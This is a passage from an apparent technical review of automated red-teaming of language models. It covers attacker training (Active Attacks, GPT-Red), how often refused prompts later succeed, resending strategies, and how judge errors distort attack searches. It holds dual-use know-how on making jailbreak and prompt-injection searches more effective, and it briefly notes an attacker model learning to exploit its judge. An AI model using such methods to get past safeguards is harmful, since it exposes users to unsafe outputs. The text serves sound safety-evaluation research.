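The full method's success rate was 17 points lower than that of the attacker trained only for success, but its attacks were about seven times as varied overall. However, the attackers had mostly learned to draw some unsafe response, regardless of the goal. When Beutel and colleagues judged the responses by each goal's own question, both methods that made several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time. A second experiment, on prompt injection, measured success only by the goal's own question, and the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

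Beutel and colleagues did not test a version that hid the verdicts from the attacker, so it isn't clear how much reading about its failures helped the attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers also lost variety during training, and that two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem.

### Changing the target

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) changes the target instead of the reward. It starts with an attacker trained using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that aims to produce prompts in proportion to their reward rather than only the best ones. Even this attacker kept to easy weaknesses, and its prompts could look varied by embedding measures while mostly concerning the same category of harm.

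Active Attacks adds a step that the program repeats at regular intervals:

- It fine-tunes the target to refuse the prompts that have succeeded so far.
- It resets the attacker to its original weights.
- It clears the stored attempts from which the attacker was learning, but keeps the successful prompts in a separate collection.

The attacker then starts again on a target against which its old attacks no longer earn a reward, so it has to look for other weaknesses. In the experiments, the variety of attacks rose for about five rounds and then levelled off. The extra fine-tuning added only about 6% to the training time, 1 hour and 18 minutes on top of 22 and a half hours.

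This discourages the attacker from repeating successful attacks but not failed ones. The program deletes the failed prompts and everything the attacker learned from them, so a new attacker can start by trying prompts that failed in the previous round. Many of those prompts would probably fail again, because the fine-tuning makes the target refuse more.

Yun and colleagues tested Active Attacks by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the target on 1,024 prompts from each approach, then attacking each copy with prompts from all of the approaches. Averaged over four target models, copies trained on prompts from Active Attacks resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for the plain GFlowNet and 82.9% for a version of the curiosity method. This is good evidence that Active Attacks found weaknesses the others missed.

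The paper's abstract compares two different attacks on two different targets when it describes an improvement in success rate from 0.07% to 31.28%, more than 400-fold. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, and the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on those from Active Attacks.

This method requires fine-tuning the target, which rules out most tests of other companies' models. After the first round, the attacker is testing a fine-tuned version of the target instead of the original. Its new attacks may well work on the original, but the team has to check.

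### GPT-Red

Testers of commercial models more often have OpenAI's problem, which is to find attacks on a series of models that keep getting harder to break. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. OpenAI designed and ran all the tests of GPT-Red described here, so the results are the developer's own claims. One round works like this:

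1. The program picks a task, a target and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the target to leak private data. It also picks the one place where the attacker may insert text, for example a web page that the target will read.
2. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the target. After each try, it gets feedback from judges and can sometimes see everything the target did.
3. The attacker submits one final attack. It gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
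4. The attacker earns a reward if the final attack succeeds. The target earns one if it resists and completes its original task. Training then updates both.

The program scores only the final attack, so a failed draft is not itself penalized. But training rewards the whole sequence of drafts that led to a success. An attacker can therefore learn to make informative mistakes and use them, which Beutel and colleagues' training method does not reward. This is probably the best case for training. It puts a general skill at learning from failure into the weights, while the particular failures stay in the attacker's context, where it can read them.

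Wallace and colleagues report that later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the target. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well mainly against that target, and were more likely to end up using only a few strategies.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a 2025 public competition in prompt injection. It removed the attacks that human contestants had written, had models write new ones, and ran them against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red had the highest success rate. Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't. The comparison couldn't have shown this, because every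 scenario was given in advance.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each target's particular weaknesses. The experiment doesn't show that the attacker found many different attacks on any one target. For that, Wallace and colleagues rely on "qualitative inspection", meaning that they read the attacks and found them diverse. They give no measure of variety like those of Zhao and colleagues or Beutel and colleagues.

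OpenAI also tested GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved extracting data from a coding agent, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. Both models ran in the same program, which let them choose which task to try next and carry lessons from one attempt to another. Over three runs, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones. Because both could carry lessons between attempts, the difference reflects GPT-Red's training. Still, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a way to remember earlier attempts even after spending about as much computing power on training it as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models.

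Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to be better for training the next attacker. This may be too optimistic, because GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Even at 4%, about half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain no success to learn from.

### Inspecting and undoing what the attacker has learned

A red team can read, count and correct the failures in a list, but not those stored in an attacker's weights. Suppose the team discovers that its judge has been marking harmful responses in Polish as refusals. It can simply delete the Polish failures from a list. But if it has trained the attacker on them, those verdicts have changed the same weights as all the others, and the only sure remedy is to go back to a copy from before the error and repeat the training. The same problem arises when the target changes and some of the old failures no longer apply.

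Auditing the attacker is also difficult. To find out whether it has properly tested financial fraud in Polish, the team could sample several thousand of its prompts and count how many fit. If few do, the attacker may have tried that combination and failed, or may never have tried it, because success with one attack also makes untried attacks less likely. In the example with eight framings, A's success alone lowered the probability of each untried framing from 12.5% to 11.6%.

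In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues reset all the attacker's weights to make it forget its old successes. The reset also erased what it had learned from failures. With a written record, they could have deleted only the successes.

A log of every training attempt would answer part of this objection by recording what the attacker tried and what the judge decided. But deleting an entry from the log would not change the attacker's weights.

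The argument for training the attack generator on its failures is that weight updates generalize across wording. Unlike a list of exact prompts or a similarity check, a weight update makes a whole family of similar prompts less likely without anyone having to define the family.

The closest evidence for this comes from Padmakumar and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write attacks for one set of goals and tested it on goals not seen in training. It succeeded more often than the untrained model, according to detectors not used in training, so what an attacker learns can carry over to new goals. They did not test whether the attacker avoids rewordings of failed prompts, and the improvement may have come entirely from learning from its successes.

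Generalization can also do harm. If a badly written prompt fails, the update may also make better prompts with a similar idea less likely. A rule that is too broad carries the same risk, but the team can read the rule.

A search can generalize and still keep its records, as Capital One's bandit system does. If some verdicts turned out wrong, a team could remove them and refit that system's small neural network to the rest. Doing the same with an attacker the size of GPT-Red would mean repeating much of a very expensive training run.

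## Whether a failed attack fails again

Banning a failed prompt saves attempts only if the prompt would have failed again. A constraint solver can safely rule out a failed combination because the conflicts it finds are permanent. But a language model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth, even if neither the prompt nor the model has changed.

A prompt's per-attack success probability is the chance that it succeeds on any one attempt. Banning a prompt after one failure loses nothing if this probability is zero, but if it is 5%, the first attempt will probably fail and the ban will discard an attack that sometimes works.

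### Why the same prompt gets different responses

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. If a model starts with a refusal 95% of the time, one response in 20 will start some other way, and the rest of that response builds on its start.

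*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services give varying responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should give the same response every time. A server processes many requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the responses diverge from there.

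*Temperature zero is not determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a Thinking Machines test in which 1,000 identical requests to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different responses. The responses first diverged at around the 103rd token. A refusal usually starts much earlier, so many of these differences would not affect the verdict. Software that always adds numbers in the same order removes the variation, but a red team can use it only if it controls the server.

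Commercial models differ in how much their responses to the same prompt vary. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A second attempt can also succeed because the attacker has changed the prompt. Such a success does not show whether the old prompt would have failed again. Some studies of repeated attempts do not separate the effect of changing the prompt from chance variation in the model's responses. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, makes a small random change to the prompt before each try, so its success rate after 100 tries reflects both.

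### HarmBench's assumption of fixed responses

When Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench in 2024, they assumed that a target always gives the same response to the same prompt. They used greedy decoding to make evaluation more efficient, since one response per prompt is then enough. They followed earlier work, including the paper that introduced TAP.

If every attack either always succeeds or always fails, a search should never resend a failed prompt. That assumption is reasonable for comparing attacks under fixed conditions, but a prompt that fails at temperature 0 may sometimes succeed in a product that samples its responses.

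### Sending 384 attacks 50 times each

Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured each attack's probability of success directly in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times (19,200 attempts in total), unchanged and with no chat history. GPT-4o was also the target and the judge, and all three ran at temperature 1.

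Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, and another group had higher rates. An attack that failed all 50 attempts can still work occasionally, because one that works 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 50. Some of the variation may also have come from the judge, which could give different verdicts on the same response.

The shape of this distribution matters more for a failure record than the average does. Imagine two attackers with the same average:

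| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-attack success probability | 10% for every attack | 100% for one attack in ten, 0% for the rest |
| Success rate on the first try | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a failed attack works on its second try | 10% | 0% |
| Share of attacks that work at least once in ten tries | 65% | 10% |

A list of failed prompts accurately predicts future failures if a prompt that fails once will always fail. The list is useless if every prompt has the same chance of success on each attempt, because a failed prompt is then as likely to work as any other. Trying each prompt only once can't distinguish between these two cases.

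### How often the verdict changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label:

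| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | Flip rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 19.4% |

The judge caused some of the flips at temperature 0. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of the requests, but the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical responses, which accounts for at least 9 of the model's 81 flips.

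These rates also include changes between refusal and partial compliance, which a red team might not count as a success. Over all 20 responses, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped. The average fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and this lower figure is a better guide to how often a failure can turn into a success.

Most failures in this experiment repeated. Of the 3,504 pairs of request and model, 87% never produced full compliance in 20 responses. For the other 454, the median expected number of tries before the first full compliance was two. These results look more like attacker B than attacker A, although 20 responses are too few to reveal most weaknesses that appear in 1% of responses. Larsen also tested only plain requests on fairly small models, and crafted attacks may behave differently.

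The topic made a large difference. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the most common label. 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The categories are rough because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, but a failed request seems much more likely to succeed later if the rules on its subject are unclear.

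Sampling more responses to the same request can reveal many more successes. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, at a common default temperature of 0.8. None succeeded with one response each, but with 100 responses each, half succeeded at least once according to the stricter judge. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The researchers leave open whether the extra successes show real weaknesses or are incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

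US government testers saw a similar rise when they repeated their attempts to hijack AI agents with planted instructions. The average success rate went from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. NIST, the US standards agency, concludes from this work that testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results.

Monteuuis and colleagues report a drop in success rates that probably reflects inconsistent judging rather than attacks failing when repeated. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower. The gap vanished when they set the judge's temperature to 0. If the target had written a new response for each verdict, some of the gap should have remained, so the ten verdicts probably concerned the same response.

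### What a run of failures establishes

Suppose a prompt has failed *n* times in a row, and let *p* be its per-attack success probability. If the attempts are independent and the target doesn't change, the chance of that run is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A large *p* makes a long run of failures unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, which comes from setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*:

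*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

After one failed attempt, a prompt could still have almost any success rate. Even after ten failures in a row, it could still work about a quarter of the time, using a 95% upper confidence bound. Getting that bound below 5% takes about 60 attempts, all of them failures, so a red team with 300 attempts could do this for only five prompts. Getting it below 1% would take nearly all 300 attempts for one prompt.

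The bound applies only to what the team has sampled. If the team sends one prompt 59 times and it fails every time, the bound applies only to that prompt's success rate. If the attacker writes 59 different prompts for the same combination of topic, framing, language and length, and all of them fail, the bound applies to the average success rate of the prompts this attacker writes for that combination. The second test takes the same number of attempts and is a much better basis for banning the combination, because it doesn't depend on the wording of one prompt.

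### A test that can stop early

A team that only needs to separate weak prompts from useful ones can use fewer attempts. Suppose it wants to know whether a prompt works 1% of the time or 10% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The sequential probability ratio test keeps a running comparison of how well the two values explain the results:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. A failure has probability 0.99 if *p* is 1% and 0.90 if *p* is 10%. Each failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in favour of 1%.
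3. A success is ten times as likely if *p* is 10%, so each success divides the ratio by 10.
4. The team stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and concludes that *p* is 1%. If the ratio falls to 1/19, it stops and concludes that *p* is 10%.

If every attempt fails, the team can stop once 1.1^*n* reaches 19. That takes

*n* = ln 19 / ln 1.1 ≈ 30.9,

which means 31 failures in a row. If the team sees one success before it stops, it needs 56 failures instead. Two successes are enough to conclude that *p* is 10%, provided there have been no more than 17 failures. A test with the number of attempts fixed in advance would need 61.

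At 31 attempts each, a budget of 300 attempts covers nine prompts, which is better than five but still very few compared with 2,400 combinations. The test also chooses between only two values, so it could put a prompt that works 4% of the time in either group. A prompt in the 1% group may still be dangerous, because someone who sends a 1% prompt 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

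### How scoring can reward resending

ASR per goal counts a goal as met after a single success, so an attacker can raise it by resending the same prompts. Suppose an attacker has one prompt for each of six goals, and each prompt works 5% of the time. If the attacker sends each prompt 50 times, it can expect an ASR per goal of 92% and an ASR per attempt of 5%, but it has tested only six prompts in 300 attempts.

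Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unchanged 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a very high temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for tips on adult dating apps. Still, if a jailbreak does no better than resending the plain request, there is no evidence that its changes to the prompt help.

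Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at why higher temperatures appear to make models less safe. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at many settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

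An attack with a small chance of success on each try can still be likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries. Suppose that two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The average success rate is 20%, and 20% of the requests succeed at least once. If the two instead succeed 84% of the time and the eight 4% of the time, the average is still 20%, but 89% of the requests can be expected to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

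Which attack works better can depend on the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that makes random changes to the text with a jailbreak called ADV-LLM. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random changes did worse on the first try but were ahead by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues model this by giving each goal its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of goals that never succeed is then roughly proportional to

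*N*^(−α).

The share of goals that have not succeeded after *N* tries falls much more slowly than (1 − *p*)^*N*, because the remaining goals are increasingly the hard ones. Under a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values the researchers use in a simulation, the average success probability is 9.1%. About 74% of goals would then succeed within 100 tries, whereas virtually all would if every goal had that average probability.

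Using the model, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per goal. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Each attempt in their setup can involve a new prompt as well as a new response, so the model describes how hard a goal is for a given attacker, not whether one fixed prompt will fail again.

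Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al. both recommend sampling as many responses to the plain request as to the attack. Nguyen et al. also want researchers to report how success grows with the number of tries.

### When to retry and when to move on

If the aim is to find as many working prompts as possible and new prompts take no effort to write, a red team should not resend a failed prompt. The failure is evidence that the prompt is weaker than average, so a new one from the same attacker is usually more likely to work. Resending is just as good only if all the attacker's prompts are equally likely to work, as attacker A's are.

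The Beta distribution can put numbers on this, with the same update that Thompson sampling uses. After *n* failures, the expected chance that the next try succeeds is

α / (α + β + *n*).

Suppose an attacker's prompts follow the distribution above, with α = 0.4 and β = 4. A new prompt has an expected chance of success of 9.1%. This drops to 7.4% after the prompt fails once, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.6% after 59. The last figure is far below the 5% upper bound because, unlike the bound, it takes into account that most of the attacker's other prompts rarely work.

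Resending makes more sense when a new prompt is expensive. The table shows how many times a team should try each prompt before giving up, if it wants the lowest total cost per working prompt and moves on after the first success:

| Cost of writing a prompt, compared with sending it once | Failures before giving up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The same | 3 |
| 10 times as much | 13 |
| 100 times as much | 71 |

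The first row applies to a team limited only by its number of queries, such as 300. If the attacker is a language model and the team pays for computing power, writing a prompt may cost about as much as getting a response, so the team should give up on a prompt after about three failures. The exact numbers depend on the assumed distribution.

The last row is realistic for attacks that use heavy computation to refine a prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one refinement step can take up to 100 times as much computing power as generating another 256-token response. In its experiments, the most efficient split of computing power between refining the prompt and sampling responses was consistently at or near 500 responses, the largest number tested.

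A team may also resend a failed prompt to find out whether that particular prompt can succeed. If a developer claims to have fixed a known attack, for example, one failed attempt is very weak support for the claim. The table of upper bounds gives the number of failures the team would need to support it.

Repeating each attack may also help an attacker learn from its failures. Freenor and colleagues looked for pairs of attacks that were similar in meaning but had very different success rates over 50 tries. They had GPT-4o use these pairs to improve the attacker's instructions. The resulting attacker did better than one improved with pairs in which each attack was tried once and one succeeded while the other failed. After a single try, a good attack can be counted as a failure through bad luck. However, the better results took 50 times as many attempts, and the researchers did not test whether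 sending 19,200 different attacks once each would have improved the attacker more.

Resending successful prompts is often more useful than resending failed ones. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, a prompt that works on its first try has only a 26% expected chance of working on the next. A team that wants to reuse its successful attacks, as examples for the attacker or as tests for the next model, should first check how often each one works.

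## Whether the verdict of failure can be trusted

If a prompt fails 59 times in a row, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is just under 5%, but this holds only if the judge would have recognised a success. Red-teaming programs also label several different events "failed", and some of these carry no information about the target.

### What a recorded failure can mean

| What happened | Is it a reason to avoid the combination? |
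|---|---|
| The target refused | Yes, though one refusal is weak evidence |
| The target answered something else | Barely, since the prompt was probably unclear |
| The target complied but gave nothing useful | Usually not |
| The attacker declined to write the test | No, because the target never received one |
| A technical error stopped the attempt | No, unless the error is permanent |
| The judge missed a success | No, because the combination works |

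Useless answers are the hardest of these to classify. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and specific to cause harm, whereas harassing text can be harmful in itself. Either way, the target didn't refuse, so a better prompt for the same combination might get a full answer. But the target may lack the information needed to answer, in which case no prompt will work.

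*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, reports that most models with safety training refuse to act as attackers. An attacker model probably refuses most often on the most serious topics. If the program logs those refusals as failed attacks, the target will look safest on the topics where it was tested least.

Technical errors can be hard to tell from defences. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial model whose provider screens requests with a classifier. They treated every request that the provider rejected on safety grounds as an empty response. These rejections are real defences, but a dropped connection could leave the same empty entry in a log. OpenAI also suspended their account during preliminary tests, and after a suspension every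 request fails, whatever it contains.

When the target is an agent, its final response may not show why an attack failed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible causes: an immediate refusal, a tool error, a missing resource and an attack that the agent abandoned halfway. All four can end in the same harmless action, but each calls for a different next attempt.

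A program can separate some of these cases with little compute. It can detect most errors and attacker refusals before running the judge, and it can check that a prompt is on topic before sending it, as TAP does. It then has to store the reason with each failure.

### Missed successes and false alarms

A judge can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a real success that it records as a failure, and a false positive is a real failure that it records as a success. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of real failures that it wrongly passes. Nguyen and colleagues give the rate that the team will observe:

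observed success rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

If a combination's attacks succeed 10% of the time and the judge is perfect, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or 35%. If the judge misses 30% of successes and never counts a failure as a success, the observed rate is 7% and the chance of ten recorded failures rises to 0.93^10, or 48%. A team that gives up after ten failures would abandon this combination about half the time. To get the upper bound on the true rate below 5%, the team would need 85 recorded failures in a row, compared with 59 if the judge were perfect.

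These figures assume that the judge's misses are spread at random, which they may not be. A judge that handles Polish badly could miss nearly every success in Polish and very few in English. A hundred recorded failures in Polish would then be almost no evidence that the attacks failed, and resending the prompts would only repeat the wrong verdicts.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the overall success rate, so checking only that rate would not reveal them. If the judge misses 30% of successes and records 3.3% of failures as successes, the observed rate in this example is about 10%, the same as the true rate. But three in ten recorded successes are false, and about one in 30 recorded failures is really a success.

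False positives accumulate when a search tries each goal many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes will record a success for about 39.5% of goals within 50 attempts, even if every attempt fails. A search that stops at the first recorded success would then never return to those goals.

### One set of attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and compared three ways of judging the results:

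- **Keyword matching** counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- **A trained classifier** gives the response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 is a success.
- **A rubric-based judge**, the language model Qwen3-30B, follows written scoring instructions from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT.

The published rubric asks whether the response is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0. Any other response scores

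(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

With a threshold of 0.5, a response with two ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one with ratings of 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes.

These are the ASRs per goal, averaged over the three models:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
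| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two of the judges and the worst according to the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses from one model that the classifier had evaluated, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were only translations.

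The row for nested fiction is more worrying for a failure record. A search that used the classifier would have recorded 150 failures out of 150, which would have been strong grounds for dropping fictional framings, while the rubric-based judge found 56 successes. However, nobody has checked the rubric-based judge against human labels in this setting, so the gap doesn't prove that the classifier was wrong. The persuasion result needs similar caution, because Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive prompts that it later helped to judge.

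The rubric also has a drawback as a source of failure records, because it requires the judge to treat a response as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant or nothing that would help the user. Refusals, off-topic answers and empty compliance therefore all score 0, although only refusals are a good reason to avoid the combination.

### Comparing judges with people

Small audits tend to find that judges count too many successes rather than too few. *SynChain* (2026), which attacks agents that operate computers, had people check 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had counted four failures as successes and missed no successes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a similar check of 97 responses, in which the main judge made five false positives and no false negatives. But the strictest of the four judges missed ten responses that people considered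 compliant. If about half of the 97 were compliant, it missed around one success in five, so the 30% in the earlier example is pessimistic but plausible.

Finding no misses among 50 real successes is only mild reassurance, because the judge could still be missing up to 6% of all real successes, using the same 95% bound as before.

Judges do much worse in larger tests under attack conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human-labelled responses from five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. Labellers scored each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 and above counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's judge was right about 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and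 58% of the time on plain requests to a larger Gemma model.

Another judge had already rated every response in the set as harmful, so the set contains few of the plain refusals that judges find easy. Because of this selection, the result does not mean that half of all verdicts are wrong, and the study cannot show how many successes judges miss overall.

Using several judges may not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but people disagreed with them. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. A red team that bans a combination because three judges all recorded failures may therefore have little more evidence than one judge would have provided.

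### Correcting for false positives, and what the correction leaves out

A judge's precision is the share of its judged successes that people confirm. Schwinn and colleagues correct an attack's success rate by multiplying it by this precision. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, the correction moved Best-of-N from the best attack to the worst. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts per goal, so the judge has thousands of chances to mistake a failure for a success.

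Limbach and colleagues build on this with a correction for each goal. A goal with *K* judged successes counts as

1 − (1 − precision)^*K*,

the chance that at least one of them is real. With a precision of 30%, a goal with one judged success counts as 0.3 and a goal with ten counts as 0.97. The formula assumes that errors on the same goal are independent, which is doubtful if the judge keeps misreading the same kind of response.

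In one test, the target model had a defence called Circuit Breakers, which makes a model produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers. The attack success rate per goal was 36.7% according to the StrongREJECT judge. One researcher then read all 65 responses that the judge had counted as successful attacks, and the rate fell to 11.7%.

The correction removes only false positives. Limbach and colleagues note that it ignores harmful responses that scored below the judge's threshold, which are the ones that corrupt a failure record. People have to read responses that the judge marked as failures to estimate how many of these there are. Schwinn and colleagues decided against this because they would have spent nearly all their labelling budget on obvious refusals.

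Reading a random sample of recorded failures would help a little. If people read 100 and find no missed success, the upper bound on the share of missed successes is 3%, so a log of 10,000 failures could still contain 300. Reading the failures behind each proposed ban is a better use of the time. A team about to ban a combination of framing and language after 29 failures has only 29 responses to read, and a single missed success among them would change the decision.

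### Errors that steer the search

Judging the saved responses again can correct the final score of a finished search but not the search itself, because the earlier verdicts determined which prompts the attacker wrote next.

Suppose two framings both succeed 20% of the time, but the judge misses half the successes of the second. A UCB rule with a constant of 0.45 would give the second framing about 40 of 300 attempts instead of 150. Judging the responses again would recover about four missed successes, but not the 20 or so that the search could have found by using the second framing in the 110 attempts it spent on the first instead.

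The error is also hard to detect, because a framing that is tried less often produces less evidence that the record is wrong. Rahman and colleagues use a single judge both to guide the attacker and to decide whether an attack succeeded. After an unsuccessful run, a language model records the patterns that failed as negative examples for later runs. If the judge missed a success, the model would therefore record a working tactic as one to avoid, and the final evaluation would repeat the mistake.

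Training can also amplify false verdicts of success. Limbach and colleagues train an attacker in cycles. In each cycle, the attacker writes prompts, a judge scores the responses, and the program trains the attacker to prefer the highest-scoring prompts to the lowest-scoring ones. If the judge favours some harmless kind of response, each cycle produces more of it. Limbach and colleagues rejected several judges for this reason. One passed empty responses as successes, and two others gave high scores to the gibberish that Circuit Breakers produces.

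They also scored the results with HarmBench's judge, which had no part in the training. These are the gains in ASR per goal over the untrained attacker, on goals not used in training:

| Defence on the target | Gain, judge used in training | Gain, HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 47 points | 10 points |
| Latent adversarial training | 22 points | 20 points |
| Continuous adversarial training | 30 points | 25 points |

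Most of the improvement on the last two targets seems to be real. The large gap on the first may have arisen because the attacker learned to exploit its judge where the target's output was hardest to read. It may also come from errors by HarmBench's judge, which gave the untrained attacker twice the success rate on that target that the other judge did.

### Partial scores

Many judges return a score, which lets a search distinguish a near miss from a flat refusal even when every attempt fails. Limbach and colleagues count a response as a success only if it scores above 0.8, but their program can use a prompt as a good example if it scores 0.35 or more. The attacker can therefore learn from its better failures on a goal it has never achieved.

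The attacker may learn only quite basic things from failed prompts. In the first cycle, the low-scoring prompts were often empty or meaningless and the high-scoring ones were mostly coherent. At that stage, the attacker learned from the failures to write sensible text and probably learned little about the target's defences.

Graded scores can also steer a search toward attacks that succeed less often. Limbach and colleagues applied the same training to PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to feedback. Against the model with Circuit Breakers, the average score on the training goals rose from 0.073 to 0.313, but the success rate fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which drew slightly harmful answers more often. An attack that always scores 0.3 has a higher average than one that scores 1 in a quarter of attempts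 and 0 otherwise, but only the second ever succeeds. MemoAttack instead estimates progress and success separately.

The verdict also depends on the threshold. With PAIR against Llama 3 8B, the ASR per goal was 68% at a threshold of 0.5 and 19% at 0.8, so raising the threshold changed about half of the goals from success to failure, even though the responses were the same.

Sometimes there are hardly any partial scores to use. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, found that TAP's scores jumped from the lowest, 1, to the highest, 10, within a single step. If all the prompts in a round score 1, TAP chooses arbitrarily which ten to keep, and it may delete one that was a single rewrite away from working.

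Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues go too far in concluding that methods which follow the score are inherently flawed. Limbach and colleagues' attacker improved by following one, and the jump may partly reflect how TAP's evaluator grades. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues' own method needs no partial scores, because it stores failed prompts and tells the attacker to write something as different from them as possible. They say its yes-or-no judge agrees with people 85% of the time, but they define agreement as a judged success that really is harmful. The figure therefore measures precision and does not measure how many successes the judge misses.

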